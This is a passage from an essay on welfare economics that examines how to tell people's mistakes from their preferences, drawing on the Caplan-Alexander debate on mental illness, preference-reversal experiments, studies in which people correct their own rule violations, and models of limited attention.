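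These results suggest that many smokers look ahead, but people who look ahead can still make mistakes. Gruber and Kőszegi also built a model in which smokers plan for the future but give the present more weight than they had planned to, and it makes many of the same predictions as the rational addiction model. If smokers are rational addicts, only the harm they do to others can justify a tax, but in Gruber and Kőszegi's model a tax can also help smokers themselves. The standard statistical test for rational addiction may also be too easy to pass. When Christopher Auld and Paul Grootendorst applied it to other goods in 2004, milk, eggs and oranges also looked like rational addictions.

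Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer more generally defended economics based only on choice, which they called "mindless economics". They argued that economic models predict choices, not what happens in brains, so brain scans can't refute them. Economists also use "welfare" to mean what people would choose. On this usage, saying that a drinker would be better off sober, although he wouldn't choose it, is closer to therapy than economics.

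This approach can deal with more inner conflict than one might expect. In 2001 Gul and Pesendorfer proposed a model in which people choose between menus before choosing from them. The value of a menu A is

U(A) = max over x in A of [u(x) + v(x)] − max over y in A of v(y)

where u measures what the person would choose if he could commit himself in advance, and v measures temptation. Suppose a man who is trying to give up gin has u = 10 and v = 0 for plain tonic, and u = 4 and v = 8 for gin. A café that serves only tonic is worth 10 to him. At a pub that serves both he drinks gin, because 4 + 8 is more than 10, and the pub is worth 12 − 8 = 4. He would therefore pay to go to the café, and an observer can discover his struggle from that choice without asking him about it. No choice in the model is a mistake.

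### Caplan's test

The economist Bryan Caplan (2006), in *The Economics of Szasz*, extends the no-mistakes view to psychiatry. He builds on Thomas Szasz, a psychiatrist who argued that calling someone mentally ill is an ethical judgement disguised as a medical one. Consumer theory distinguishes constraints, which limit what people can do, from preferences, which determine what they want to do. Caplan says that physical illness mainly tightens constraints; a paralysed person, for example, can't walk. But he models alcoholism as an unusually strong preference for alcohol over other goods, and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) as a strong dislike of work combined with a taste for variety.

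Caplan argues that the preferences he attributes to people with mental illnesses are extreme but not inconsistent. For example, someone with antisocial personality disorder who always puts himself first may have a more predictable preference ordering than the rest of us, who try to balance our own interests against other people's. Caplan even suggests that some delusions are choices. A man who believes he is fighting powerful enemies may enjoy feeling important, and may have relaxed his standards of evidence to keep the belief. Caplan claims that a large share of mental illnesses are preferences, though not necessarily all of them.

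For unclear cases, Caplan proposes the "Gun-to-the-Head Test". If a threat would change someone's behaviour, they were able to act differently, so the behaviour was a preference. If it wouldn't, the behaviour was probably a constraint. An Econlib summary of the dispute compares a diabetic, who can't normalise her insulin by willpower even at gunpoint, with an overeater, who can put down the doughnut. Incentives are usually milder than a gun, but Caplan cites evidence that people buy fewer hard drugs when prices rise, and that many heavy users will stop for a moderate payment.

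Williams's drinker shows a gap in the test. If we threaten to shoot him for drinking petrol, he will agree that petrol is disgusting and go on drinking what he thinks is gin. The threat fails, which suggests he cannot stop. If we threaten to shoot him for drinking from that bottle, he puts it down at once, which suggests he preferred to drink from it. The test can only classify his drinking as a constraint or a preference, but the natural answer is that he made a mistake.

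### Flu, migraine and a demon

In *Contra Caplan on Mental Illness* (2015), the psychiatrist Scott Alexander compares Alice, who has depression and ADHD, with Bob, an executive who has the flu. Both call in sick, can't concentrate and lie in bed all day, and both would rather be working. Alexander asks why Caplan says that Alice has unusual preferences but Bob has a constraint, when they behave the same way. He thinks Caplan is relying on assumptions about the causes, and that these assumptions may be wrong. For example, one theory of depression is that the immune system sends the same signals to rest as it would during an infection.

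In *Scott Alexander on Mental Illness*, Caplan replies that the flu changes both what people can do and what they want to do. When he is ill, he can't lift as much weight, and he doesn't feel like lifting any. He also thinks every action is something a person either wanted to do or had to do, so a few hard cases don't undermine the distinction. Economists use this distinction successfully to explain how people choose careers, houses and religions.

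Alexander (2020), in *Contra Contra Contra Caplan On Psych*, answers that people with the flu don't complain about how much they can lift. The symptoms they care about, such as feeling too ill to work, mostly look like preferences on Caplan's test, as do the symptoms of many other physical illnesses. Someone with a migraine lies in a dark room clutching her head, but she would go to a loud party if the alternative were death. If Caplan says that she can't stop her pain even at gunpoint, a psychiatrist can equally say that an anxious person can't stop feeling anxious.

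The boundary between a preference and a constraint is also hard to locate. In *Sure, Whatever, Let's Try Another Contra Caplan On Mental Illness*, Alexander imagines that he has run 5 km, as far as he usually can, when a demon threatens to kill him unless he runs another. He manages it, and then another, and after a worse threat he manages a final 100 metres before he collapses. On Caplan's test, he preferred not to run the first 7.1 km and was unable to run any further. But he seems to have been stopped by the same thing that had made the last few metres possible only under a terrible threat. Alexander would say that the difficulty was a constraint all along, and grew until no incentive could overcome it.

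Caplan could accept this and still use the test, just as we can distinguish day from night without saying exactly when dusk ends. But the demon example does show that being able to do something under an enormous incentive is weak evidence of how hard it is to do without one.

### What the threat adds

To explain why people so often act against their own wishes, Alexander distinguishes goals, which people want to have, from urges, which they would rather be without. He illustrates the conflict with a simple model based on research into lampreys, in which different parts of the brain bid for different actions and the highest bid wins. He gives an imaginary alcoholic these bids:

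| Stage | Drinking | Staying sober |
|---|---|---|
| At first | 200 | 100 |
| After taking a drug that reduces craving and joining Alcoholics Anonymous | 180 | 120 |
| After therapy and a warning from his boss | 180 | 150 |
| After staking $20,000 on staying sober and reading a book on self-control | 180 | 190 |
| After a friend dies and he stops going to meetings | 200 | 170 |

The drinker becomes sober at the fourth stage and relapses at the fifth. Threatening him with a gun would add thousands to the bid for staying sober, so he would stop. But nobody threatens him with a gun in his ordinary life, and Alexander thinks the fact that he would stop at gunpoint doesn't make his drinking any more welcome to him.

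Alexander's account is closer to Caplan's than it seems. In both, people always act on their strongest motive, and Alexander's main addition is that we should care more about some motives than others. *Mental Disorders Involve Limits on Control, Not Extreme Preferences* (Sripada 2022) rejects the assumption that people always do what they most want. Sripada argues that spontaneous urges lead to action unless people suppress them, and that people have a limited ability to do so. In the Stroop task, for example, people see the word "red" printed in blue and have to name the colour of the ink, which requires suppressing a tendency to read the word. If someone says "red" by accident, we wouldn't conclude that she most wanted to say it.

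Sripada agrees that someone with obsessive compulsive disorder would stop washing her hands at gunpoint. No single urge is especially hard to resist, but she may have hundreds of them a day for years. Resisting is unpleasant, and it uses the same mental resources she needs for planning and solving problems. Threatening her once only tests whether she can resist one urge, when her problem is resisting all of them. In ADHD, the difficulty is more that distractions get through too often. For example, if someone faces 100 distractions a day and has a 98% chance of resisting each one, she will give in about twice a day on average and resist them all on only 13% of days.

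Caplan could say that the woman who washes her hands would rather give in to the urge than spend her whole life resisting it. This may be true, since resisting is a real burden. The explanation is less plausible for accidental slips, because it would require a separate preference for each moment when attention fails.

### What would count against the view?

Alexander complains that Caplan's theory is unfalsifiable. Some psychotic people keep attacking police who have threatened to shoot them, perhaps because they believe they are invincible. The threat doesn't change what they do, but Caplan could still say that they preferred to attack and be shot. An observer who never admits that people make mistakes could also say that Williams's drinker has always liked petrol, that he likes it only when he believes it is gin, or that he likes surprises.

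Economists reasonably reply that a general framework doesn't need to be falsifiable if it produces particular theories that are. For example, if smokers had ignored taxes that were about to take effect, that would have been evidence against the theory of rational addiction. In *Mental Illness and Behaviorism*, Caplan likewise compares two explanations, claiming that strange preferences usually fit the facts better than illness does.

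But the reply works only if something restricts the preferences we may ascribe. Stigler and Becker restricted them by assuming that people's tastes are alike. Caplan's argument depends on the opposite assumption, that tastes vary enormously, as between monks and prostitutes or chief executives and beach bums. This is probably more realistic, but it gives up the restriction that made Stigler and Becker's approach informative. His remaining test can show that an apparent preference is really a constraint, but, as the petrol example showed, it was not designed to show that a choice was a mistake.

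### What happens after a correction?

If Williams's drinker really liked petrol, he would be pleased to learn what he is drinking and would ask for petrol next time. Instead, he will spit it out and look for the gin. The theory that he likes petrol therefore fits his first choice but wrongly predicts almost every later one.

We can explain this case by saying that he preferred gin and had a false belief, but that doesn't explain a slip of habit like the driver's wrong turning towards her office. Suppose the man keeps his gin on the left of a shelf. This morning his wife told him that she had moved it to the right and put petrol in its place. He remembers this, but in the evening he reaches to the left out of habit. A defender of the no-mistakes view could call the habit a constraint, since reaching to the right didn't occur to the man. But he would have reached to the right with a gun at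 his head, so on Caplan's test the habit is a preference. If we call it a constraint anyway, we are using the word to cover mistakes as well.

The best reply is that when someone starts choosing differently, we can't tell from that alone whether a mistake was corrected or his preferences changed. Caplan points out that alcohol makes shy people more sociable, which doesn't prove that shyness is an error. Alexander describes a psychotic patient who screamed threats at him every day, then thanked him after two weeks of medication and, as far as Alexander knows, went on taking it. Caplan could say that the drug changed the patient's preferences, and that someone with the new preferences would naturally approve of the drug.

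This reply is much stronger for drugs than for information. Telling the man what is in the bottle gives him a fact and doesn't change his liking for gin. We can use that liking to predict his next choice before we tell him, which we couldn't do if the news simply gave him new tastes. The patient is harder to judge because the medication might have changed what he cares about as well as how well he reasons. Alexander's evidence is that many patients keep taking antipsychotics even though the drugs often make people feel miserable. These patients are unlikely to want the misery itself, so the drugs are presumably giving them something they do want.

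### Signal and noise

When the man tastes the petrol, he will say that he made a mistake. On the no-mistakes view, he could not have been mistaken, because his preference was whatever he chose.

People on LessWrong have argued about whether the idea of such mistakes makes sense. One participant held that people's actual preferences are incomplete and sometimes circular, so any method of turning them into a single consistent ordering has to change some of them. This participant said we observe only whims and saw no reason to think there was a uniquely correct way to tidy them up. The other replied that when we ask what someone prefers, we want the correct answer, which may not be the one they give. People's answers contain noise, the second participant argued, because questions in plain English are too vague and the full consequences of a choice are too complicated for anyone to grasp. The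 second participant thought it made no sense to count that noise as part of a person's preferences, and added that people recognise some of their own errors and don't want them treated as correct by definition.

The sceptic answered that we then need at least a conceptual way of telling signal from noise, and asked whether a market price also has an ideal value that real-world noise obscures. This is a good challenge, because a price seems to be just what people pay. But stock exchanges can cancel some trades as obvious errors, for instance when someone has typed an extra zero, without knowing the share's ideal price. Similarly, we don't need a complete account of what the drinker wants to be confident that he didn't want petrol.

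The sceptic is right that removing the errors we recognise may not leave a single consistent ordering of preferences. Both participants could be partly right, since some choices are clearly noise and others may have no correct answer.

Defenders of the no-mistakes view can also question what people say about their errors. Caplan notes that expressing regret helps people avoid blame, so an alcoholic who says he wants to stop may just be making excuses. Alexander replies with the case of a man who stays sober for three years, goes to Alcoholics Anonymous three times a week, binges one day and then attempts suicide out of shame. Few people would have blamed him for one binge, so a wish to avoid blame is a very implausible explanation for what he did. Caplan's better answer is that people can feel sincere conflict and remorse without being ill. Judas, for example, regretted betraying Jesus, and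 we don't usually say he had a disease.

This seems right, but it helps Caplan only in the argument about illness. If remorse can be sincere, some people believe they acted against their own aims. Caplan could reply that such people would pay to restrain themselves, like the man who chose the café. He says that if inner conflict of this kind mattered much, stickK.com, a website where people can stake money on keeping their resolutions, would be a technology giant. But people who underestimate how hard it will be to keep a resolution have little reason to pay for help.

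### Inferred and endorsed preferences

Another discussion on LessWrong distinguished two meanings of "preference", which we can call inferred and endorsed preferences. A person's inferred preferences are the ones that would explain everything they do if they were fully rational. Their endorsed preferences are the desires they consciously feel, or would feel if they understood themselves and their situation better.

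The man endorses a preference for gin throughout, but the preferences inferred from what he does may include petrol this evening until 8.03 and gin from then on. A description of such inferred preferences usually has to be long and full of dates to fit everything a person does.

The participant who drew the distinction thought that inferred preferences were usually enough for an AI system, since we mainly care what it will do. If a machine makes paperclips on some days and destroys them on others, we can say that it has odd preferences, without supposing that it also has consistent ones it fails to act on. With people we also care about their conscious wishes, particularly the ones that survive reflection, so we need the other sense of "preference" as well.

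Alexander's distinction between goals and urges is a version of this one, but it doesn't cover Williams's drinker. He feels no unwelcome urge to drink, and he fully approves of drinking until he tastes the petrol. To count his drinking as a mistake, we have to ask what he would endorse if he knew the facts. This adds a difficulty, because learning enough facts might change what he cares about.

### Another glass of petrol

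Suppose a helper sees the man mix petrol with tonic and concludes that he likes the drink. Before the man has taken a sip, the helper pours him a second glass and orders more petrol. If the helper allows for false beliefs but not for habits, he will tell the man that the bottle contains petrol, but will still hand him the bottle whenever he reaches to the left out of habit.

Such a helper does more harm than the man would have done alone, so it is no defence that he only does what the man would have done anyway. Left to himself, the man would have stopped after one mouthful, and fetching his own bottle gives him time to notice an error. An efficient helper removes these checks and can repeat an error on a scale that the man could never have managed.

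Caplan suggests a better defence. He asks whether Alexander would treat patients any differently if they said, "I've gotten tired of my self-destructive preferences, please help me". People have preferences about their preferences, and a helper can serve those too. If a drinker asks for help giving up gin, the helper can find him a doctor without deciding that he is ill or irrational.

This is humane, but it also concedes a good deal. At noon the man asks the helper to keep gin away from him, and at nine in the evening he asks for a glass. Both requests are choices. A helper who refuses the gin gives the earlier request more authority than the later one, and the choices alone don't justify that. Gul and Pesendorfer's model can represent the conflict exactly, but someone still has to decide whether helping the man means honouring the choice he makes in advance or the one he makes at the bar.

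### A machine that causes slapping

The no-mistakes view also has an odd moral consequence if we think people's preferences deserve respect. Alexander imagines a machine that gives Caplan a constant urge to slap himself. Caplan doesn't enjoy it or think it reasonable, but he can't keep resisting, and he loses his job and his friends. If the slapping reveals his preference, we seem to have a reason to let him continue. If the machine broke and gave him an urge to pull his hair instead, we would have a reason to respect that. It seems absurd that a fault in a machine could create such a reason, or that the drinker's habit of reaching to the left of the shelf could.

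Alexander thinks some real cases are similar. He says streptococcal infection causes some childhood obsessive-compulsive disorder, so a child may wash her hands fifty times a day because of bacteria.

Caplan's best reply is that every preference has a cause. If scientists found that nuns had unusual brain chemistry, we wouldn't conclude that being a nun was a mental illness. So an unusual cause isn't enough to discredit a preference, and Alexander agrees that biology alone can't settle the argument.

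Suppose the machine had made Caplan love opera. We would object to anyone using it on him without his permission, but if he now enjoyed opera and was glad that he did, we would have some reason to let him keep going. We seem to have no such reason to let the slapping continue, because he gets nothing out of it and wants it to stop. The no-mistakes view treats both cases alike, because in both he does what the machine makes him want to do.

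### The opposite danger

If we can say that people don't want what they choose, we can use this to overrule anyone whose choices we dislike. In 1973 the American Psychiatric Association voted to remove homosexuality from its list of mental illnesses. Caplan points out that no new experiment had refuted the old classification. Psychiatrists' moral judgement had changed, or at least their willingness to express it while gay activists were protesting. When someone asked Robert Spitzer, who headed the committee responsible for the list, whether he would consider removing fetishism and voyeurism, he said he hadn't given it much thought, and that this was perhaps because fetishists and voyeurs hadn't organised and forced psychiatrists to.

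Caplan also describes the economist Deirdre McCloskey. When she decided to live as a woman, psychiatrists twice had her briefly committed to hospital against her will. She asked not to have to explain why, a courtesy people readily give to someone who likes peach ice cream. The psychiatrists couldn't understand her preference and took this as a sign that something was wrong with her. We all use ourselves as a model for other people. This works well for petrol, which almost nobody enjoys, but badly where people differ, which is also where we are most likely to find someone's choices strange.

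Asking which preferences people endorse is only a partial safeguard. Caplan suspects that most gay teenagers would take a pill that permanently removed their attraction to their own sex, and asks whether this shows that they are sick. Alexander accepts that the problem is real. A gay man in a traditional religious community may wish he didn't have his desires, and someone of normal weight who wants to be as thin as a model may resent being hungry. In both cases, the person's surroundings may have taught them to reject a desire that does them no harm. If we simply help them suppress it, we may be serving their neighbours' preferences.

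Alexander doesn't think any definition of disease will deal with all such cases. He would let people decide which of their desires to change and support them when they ask for help. He says that about 95% of people who see a psychiatrist outside hospital go by choice, as do about half of those who enter a psychiatric hospital. The rest of the hospital patients are there because someone has judged them a danger to themselves or others. Alexander defends some of these decisions but admits that psychiatrists can stretch the criteria. Szasz compared involuntary commitment to slavery and wanted to abolish it. Caplan allows that the burden some people place on their families might justify committing them, but says it is misleading to call commitment a benefit to the patient.

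Caplan's distinction is useful even to someone who rejects the rest of his argument. When we lock someone up to protect other people, we should have to show that they are in danger. If we can say instead that he doesn't really want to leave, we may never have to justify locking him up, because we can dismiss his protests as symptoms.

Never intervening can also be disastrous. Prader-Willi syndrome, a genetic condition, causes such severe hunger that parents have to lock up their food. Alexander retells a newspaper account of a 17-year-old with the syndrome who ate so much at a family party that his stomach ruptured, and he died soon afterwards. Relatives had seen him eating too much and hadn't told his parents. His hunger differed from other people's mainly in degree, so a rule against interfering with anyone's appetite would have applied to him too.

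If we are wrong about what someone wants, the harm we do depends partly on how we act on that belief. If we tell the drinker that his bottle contains petrol and he already knew, we have wasted a few seconds of his time. We need to be much surer that he is mistaken before we take the bottle away and lock him in his room. John Stuart Mill thought that we may seize a man who is about to step onto an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn him, since he doesn't want to fall into the river. But if the man might cross safely, Mill thought we should warn him and let him decide, because only he can judge whether crossing is worth the risk.

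Even a warning doesn't always tell us what the man wants. If he hears us and still drinks the petrol, he may not believe us, he may be acting from habit, he may want to hurt himself, or he may be one of the very few people who like it. Most of us would take the glass from him before finding out which. That is probably right with petrol, because the harm is severe and so few people want it. If we did the same with gin, we would often be stopping someone from having what he wanted.

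## How can people's mistakes be told apart from their preferences?

Drinking petrol is easy to recognise as a mistake because almost nobody likes it. Economists usually want to know about preferences that vary from person to person, such as how much risk someone will accept for a bigger prize, and there is no obvious right answer to compare that person's choices with. Economists can look for choices that conflict with each other, but they then have to decide which one was the mistake.

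### How inconsistent are people?

In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported a conflict that many people fall into when they evaluate bets. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott later used pairs like this one:

- A safe bet, with a 35 in 36 chance of winning $4 and otherwise a loss of $1.
- A long shot, with an 11 in 36 chance of winning $16 and otherwise a loss of $1.50.

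Suppose a safe bet and a long shot are each worth about $3.85 on average. When people choose between such bets, they often take the safe one. But when asked the lowest price they would accept for each, many of the same people ask more for the long shot, which is called a preference reversal. Of Lichtenstein and Slovic's 173 subjects, 127 did this for every pair in which they had chosen the safe bet.

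Suppose someone chooses the safe bet over the long shot, but would sell the safe bet for $3.50 and wouldn't sell the long shot for less than $6. She then seems to prefer the long shot to $5, $5 to the safe bet, and the safe bet to the long shot, which is the same kind of cycle as the stamp collector's.

Grether and Plott suspected that the experiments were flawed, perhaps because subjects hadn't bothered to think when no money was at stake, or had asked for high prices out of a habit of bargaining. In 1979 they published a version designed to rule out such explanations. When subjects chose the safe bet, they still put a higher price on the long shot 56% of the time without real stakes and 70% with them. The opposite reversal was much rarer, at 11% and 13%, whereas careless errors should have been split more evenly between the two directions.

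In 1990 Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman investigated where the conflict comes from by also having people choose between each bet and a sum of cash between the two prices. If our subject prices the long shot at $6 but then takes $5 over it, her price is too high to match her choice. Overpricing of the long shot accounted for about two thirds of the reversals, and only about a tenth were real cycles among choices. A likely reason is that people asked for a price in dollars start from the prize in dollars and don't adjust it enough. So the conflict comes mostly from the pricing, but calling the price a mistake assumes that choosing is a better guide to what she prefers.

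Syngjoo Choi, Shachar Kariv, Wieland Müller and Dan Silverman (2014) measured inconsistency in a much broader group, 1,182 members of a Dutch household panel. Each member divided 25 budgets between two assets, whose prices changed from one budget to the next. Only one asset would pay out, and both were equally likely to be the one. The members averaged 0.88 on Afriat's efficiency index, on which Tom's shopping scored 0.8 and Nora's scored 1. Simulated people who chose at random averaged about 0.66.

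People with more education and higher incomes tended to score higher. Among otherwise similar people, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with 15–19% more household wealth. It is hard to see why unusual tastes alone would go with being poorer, so this is some evidence that low scores reflect poor decisions. But the index doesn't show which decisions were poor, and it can miss mistakes entirely. Someone who put every budget into the first asset would score a perfect 1, although whenever that asset was more expensive, she could have had the same chance of a larger payout by buying the other.

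### Letting people correct themselves

Savage found that his choices between lotteries violated the independence axiom. He changed one and wrote that he had "corrected an error". Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, gave 110 people, mostly students, the chance to do the same.

The subjects first said which rules they wanted their choices to follow. If a subject accepted the rule of transitivity, for example, and chose A over B and B over C, then A would be selected over C for her. If she rejected the rule, she would make that choice herself. Subjects accepted the six standard rules about 85% of the time. They accepted the opposite rules, such as one requiring C over A in the same situation, only about 10% of the time, so they weren't just agreeing to everything.

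The subjects then answered 33 questions about lotteries, many of which earlier researchers had used to get people to violate the rules. Subjects who had accepted a rule violated it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for those who hadn't, so wanting to follow a rule didn't help people follow it. Finally, Nielsen and Rehbeck showed each subject any accepted rule she had broken, beside the choices that broke it. She could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or change nothing.

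| Rule | Violations | Changed choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the same way when the same pair comes up again | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Ignore a part that both lotteries share, whatever it is | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
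| Dominance: take the lottery with better chances of higher prizes | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| All six | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| The opposite rules | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% |

When people resolved a conflict between their choices and a standard rule, they were more than three times as likely to change their choices as to give up the rule. With the opposite rules, they more often gave up the rule. Nielsen and Rehbeck count a violation as a mistake if the person wouldn't have made it had she known she was breaking the rule. By this definition, nearly half the violations were mistakes. This figure depends heavily on the mix of questions, since 41% of the violations were of one rule, dominance.

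The 37% who left the conflict alone are harder to interpret. They may have been tired, since subjects left more conflicts unresolved towards the end, although in the main experiment this difference could easily have been due to chance. They may not have understood why their choices broke the rule. Or they may have liked the rule in general but wanted an exception to it.

Some of the corrections are open to doubt too, because some subjects may just have been deferring to whatever rule they were shown. In an online version with 500 people, which tested only independence, people changed their choices to fit the rule in 31% of violations, and to fit its opposite just as often. People who did worse on a test of careful thinking were about twice as likely to change their choices to fit independence as to drop it, while those who did better were about equally likely to do either.

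Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the original data and repeated part of the experiment with 451 people. They also found that people want to follow the standard rules, but that people treat breaking a rule as a mistake only when the rule is transitivity or the independence of irrelevant alternatives. They suggest that the other rules may be too complicated for people to notice when they have broken them. If so, someone who sticks to a choice that breaks one of those rules may still be making a mistake.

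Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, suspected that the original design made the rules look too good. Sensible rules seem especially attractive beside absurd ones, and the experiment gave people no reason to want to break them. Herweg and colleagues left out the absurd rules and used pairs of lotteries like this one, in which one random number decides what both lotteries pay:

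| Chance | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Lottery 2 | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Lottery 1 is better by the rule of dominance. Each lottery has a 20% chance of paying €30, but lottery 1 has a 42% chance of paying €9 and lottery 2 only 38%. However, someone who takes lottery 1 may end up with nothing, knowing that she would have won €30 with lottery 2. In an earlier experiment with smaller prizes, 42% of people chose lottery 2. A person who expects to feel strong regret may have a good reason to choose lottery 2.

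Herweg and colleagues let all 237 subjects reconsider every rule, including the ones they hadn't wanted or hadn't broken. They counted a violation as intentional if the subject ended up rejecting the rule and still breaking it, and as a mistake if she ended up accepting the rule and following it. Of the violations that fitted either description, about 70% were intentional and 30% were mistakes. Dominance was the only rule for which the two were about equally common.

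These results conflict less than they seem to. Nielsen and Rehbeck let people reconsider a rule only if they had accepted it, which left out those most likely to break it on purpose. Herweg and colleagues included those people but set aside anyone who kept accepting a rule while breaking it. Both teams also picked lotteries that would produce violations, so neither percentage measures what share of everyday violations are mistakes.

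Both experiments assume that a person's later choice is a better guide to her preference than her earlier one. This is reasonable if she has only come to understand her choices better in between, but less so if she has also come to think that the experimenter would like her to be consistent.

### Choices that never go the other way

Most economic data come from people who were never asked to reconsider their choices. In 2009 Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a cautious way to use such data. They rank x above y only if the person never chooses y when x is available. If she sometimes chooses x and sometimes y when both are available, they leave the two unranked.

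Suppose a café has three dishes, and its menu changes from day to day. A regular customer, Priya, makes these choices:

| On the menu | Priya orders |
|---|---|
| Soup, burger | Soup |
| Burger, curry | Burger |
| Soup, curry | Curry |
| Soup, burger, curry | Soup |

Her choices from the three pairs form a cycle, but when all three dishes are on the menu she has to pick one, and any pick breaks the cycle. She orders soup. She chose curry when the only options were soup and curry, so she has now chosen each over the other, and Bernheim and Rangel leave them unranked. They rank soup above the burger because she never orders the burger when she could have soup, and the burger above curry because she never orders curry when she could have a burger.

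This method needs no theory of how Priya makes decisions, but it assumes that she doesn't prefer one option to another if she never chooses it over the other. The method therefore counts a mistake she makes every time as a preference, because none of her other choices conflict with it.

Bernheim and Rangel let the economist discard a choice when there is other evidence that the person misunderstood her options. Their example is American visitors to Britain who look left, see no cars and step out in front of traffic coming from the right. We can see that they looked the wrong way, so we treat stepping out as a mistake and not as a sign that they want to be run over.

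Patel (2025), in *Price-Based Attention and Welfare*, describes how Raj Chetty, Adam Looney and Kory Kroft applied this idea to sales tax, which American shops usually add at the till. When they put the full price on the shelf, people bought significantly less. The researchers assumed that shoppers choose correctly when the price they see includes the tax, and used those choices to judge the others. The experiment shows that the label affects what people buy. Treating the choices made with the full price as correct is a further assumption, but it is easy to accept here because shoppers pay the tax either way.

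### Options that go unnoticed

Yusufcan Masatlioglu, Daisuke Nakajima and Erkut Ozbay showed in 2012 that Bernheim and Rangel's rule can misidentify a person's preference if she doesn't notice all her options. Priya's four choices, which come from an abstract example in Akgün and Gerasimou's *Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice* (2026), show how this can happen.

Suppose Priya likes curry best, then soup, then burgers. The menu has a large photograph of the burger next to the curry, so she overlooks the curry whenever there is a burger. She orders curry when the menu has only soup and curry, the burger when it has only the burger and curry, and soup when it has all three or only soup and the burger. Her preferences and this oversight explain all four choices, but Bernheim and Rangel's rule puts the burger above curry, her favourite.

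Masatlioglu and colleagues try to work out which dishes Priya noticed. They assume that removing a dish she hadn't noticed doesn't change which other dishes she notices. When the menu has soup, curry and a burger, she orders soup, but when the café removes the burger, she orders curry. She must therefore have noticed the burger, or removing it would have changed nothing. Since she noticed it and still ordered soup, she prefers soup to the burger.

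We can learn nothing more about her from this method. Curry could be her favourite, her second choice or the dish she likes least, because some pattern of attention would explain her choices in each case. If she likes it least, for instance, she must have overlooked the soup on the day she ordered curry.

The assumption about attention also won't suit everyone. Some people overlook dishes because the menu is too long, and removing a dish they hadn't noticed may make it short enough to read properly. For them, Akgün and Gerasimou use a rival model, which assumes that anything a person notices on a long menu she would also notice on a shorter one. Priya ordered soup from the menu of three dishes, so she must also have noticed it when only soup and curry were available. She ordered curry that time, so on this assumption she prefers curry to soup. We can't tell how much she likes the burger.

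The same four lunches therefore show that Priya prefers soup to burgers, or that she prefers curry to soup, depending on what we assume about her attention. We could find out more by watching her eyes or pointing out the curry. If she orders it from every menu once we point it out, she had probably been overlooking it.

### What the chooser believes

Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin argued in 2007 and 2008 that economists can find some mistakes by working out what people believe. One of their examples is the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a coin is due to land tails after several heads in a row.

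Suppose a woman has watched a fair coin land heads three times. She finds two tickets equally good: one pays £10 if the next toss is tails, and the other pays £10 if a ball drawn at random from a bag is red, where 60 of the 100 balls are red. She seems to think that tails is 60% likely, though it is 50% likely. She then pays £5.50 for the ticket on tails. By her own estimate, the ticket is worth 0.6 × £10 = £6 on average, which is more than she paid, so she may be rather cautious. Someone who assumed that she knew the odds would think she enjoyed gambling, because the ticket is really worth only 0.5 × £10 = £5 on average. If someone persuaded her that the odds were even, she might not pay £5.50 again.

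Like Savage's method, this works only if £10 is worth the same to her however the coin lands. That assumption is much safer here than for the surgeon's bets on his wife's operation. The economist must also know the true odds, which are harder to work out for a marriage or a career than for a coin.

Kőszegi and Rabin's approach also works only for mistakes that come from false beliefs. Grether and Plott told their subjects the odds, so misjudging the odds is unlikely to explain why people priced the long shot so highly.

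### What newer models can identify

Several recent papers study how much more economists could learn from ordinary choices if they knew something about the mistakes people make. Patel considers shoppers who ignore anything above a certain price, which is a realistic habit. For about half the students in one survey Patel cites, a high price affected which smartphones they would consider.

Suppose everyone buys a product when it is free, and sales fall steadily as the price rises until nobody buys it at $3. One explanation is that everyone pays attention but values the product differently, at anything from nothing to $3. Another is that everyone values it at $3 or more, but each person stops looking at it above a different price. Both explanations predict exactly the same sales. If the price rises from $1 to $2, they give these losses:

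| Share of people | What they do | Loss if values differ | Loss if attention differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | Don't buy at either price | $0 | $0 |
| One third | Buy at both prices | $1 | $1 |
| One third | Stop buying | Between $0 and $1 | At least $2 |

Suppose the price of a product rises from $1 to $2. People who stop buying it because it isn't worth $2 to them lose at most $1 each. People who stop because they no longer notice it, even though it is worth at least $3 to them, lose at least $2 each.

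Patel shows that sales data can identify the exact loss if everyone has the same preference and some people pay attention at any price. Those people stop buying only when the product is no longer worth the money, so the price at which the last sales disappear shows what it is worth to everyone. Without such people, the data give only a minimum for the loss, as in the table. The result depends mainly on the assumption that everyone has the same preference, which lets the economist use attentive shoppers' choices to judge what inattentive ones have lost. Patel admits that drawing conclusions about one person's welfare from other people's choices is unappealing, and suggests checking those conclusions with experiments where possible.

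Akgün and Gerasimou test how informative several models are about real people, using two experiments in which members of a social network for knitters chose between patterns. In the first, 277 people chose from every possible menu drawn from four dresses, and 195 of them were perfectly consistent. Masatlioglu and colleagues' model of attention explained every choice made by 75 of the other 82, but it also explained every choice made by 37% of simulated people who chose at random. In the second experiment, which used five ponchos and left out some menus, the model explained everyone's choices, including those of every random chooser.

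We also learn little about what anyone prefers from a model this flexible. For the dresses, each person the model could explain fitted about 1,900 combinations of preference and attention on average. Akgün and Gerasimou reduce these to about eight by discarding any combination if there is another with the same preference in which the person notices more. This seems sensible, but it assumes people are as attentive as their behaviour allows. It also doesn't help us choose between different preferences. Priya's 11 combinations fall to three, one for each place curry could have in her ranking.

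The alternative is to suppose that each person has an ordinary ranking and slipped once or twice. This usually left only one possible ranking, and most people's choices fit it better than random choices would be likely to. We can therefore learn more about someone's preferences from an explanation that accepts a few errors than from one that fits every choice. The explanation may still be wrong if the errors aren't random, as when a person repeatedly overlooks the same dish.

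Sometimes we can see only what a whole crowd chose. Suppose a café's customers all like curry better than soup. Attentive customers always order it, while hurried ones order each dish half the time. If 80% of all orders are for curry, then 60% of the customers must be attentive:

0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8

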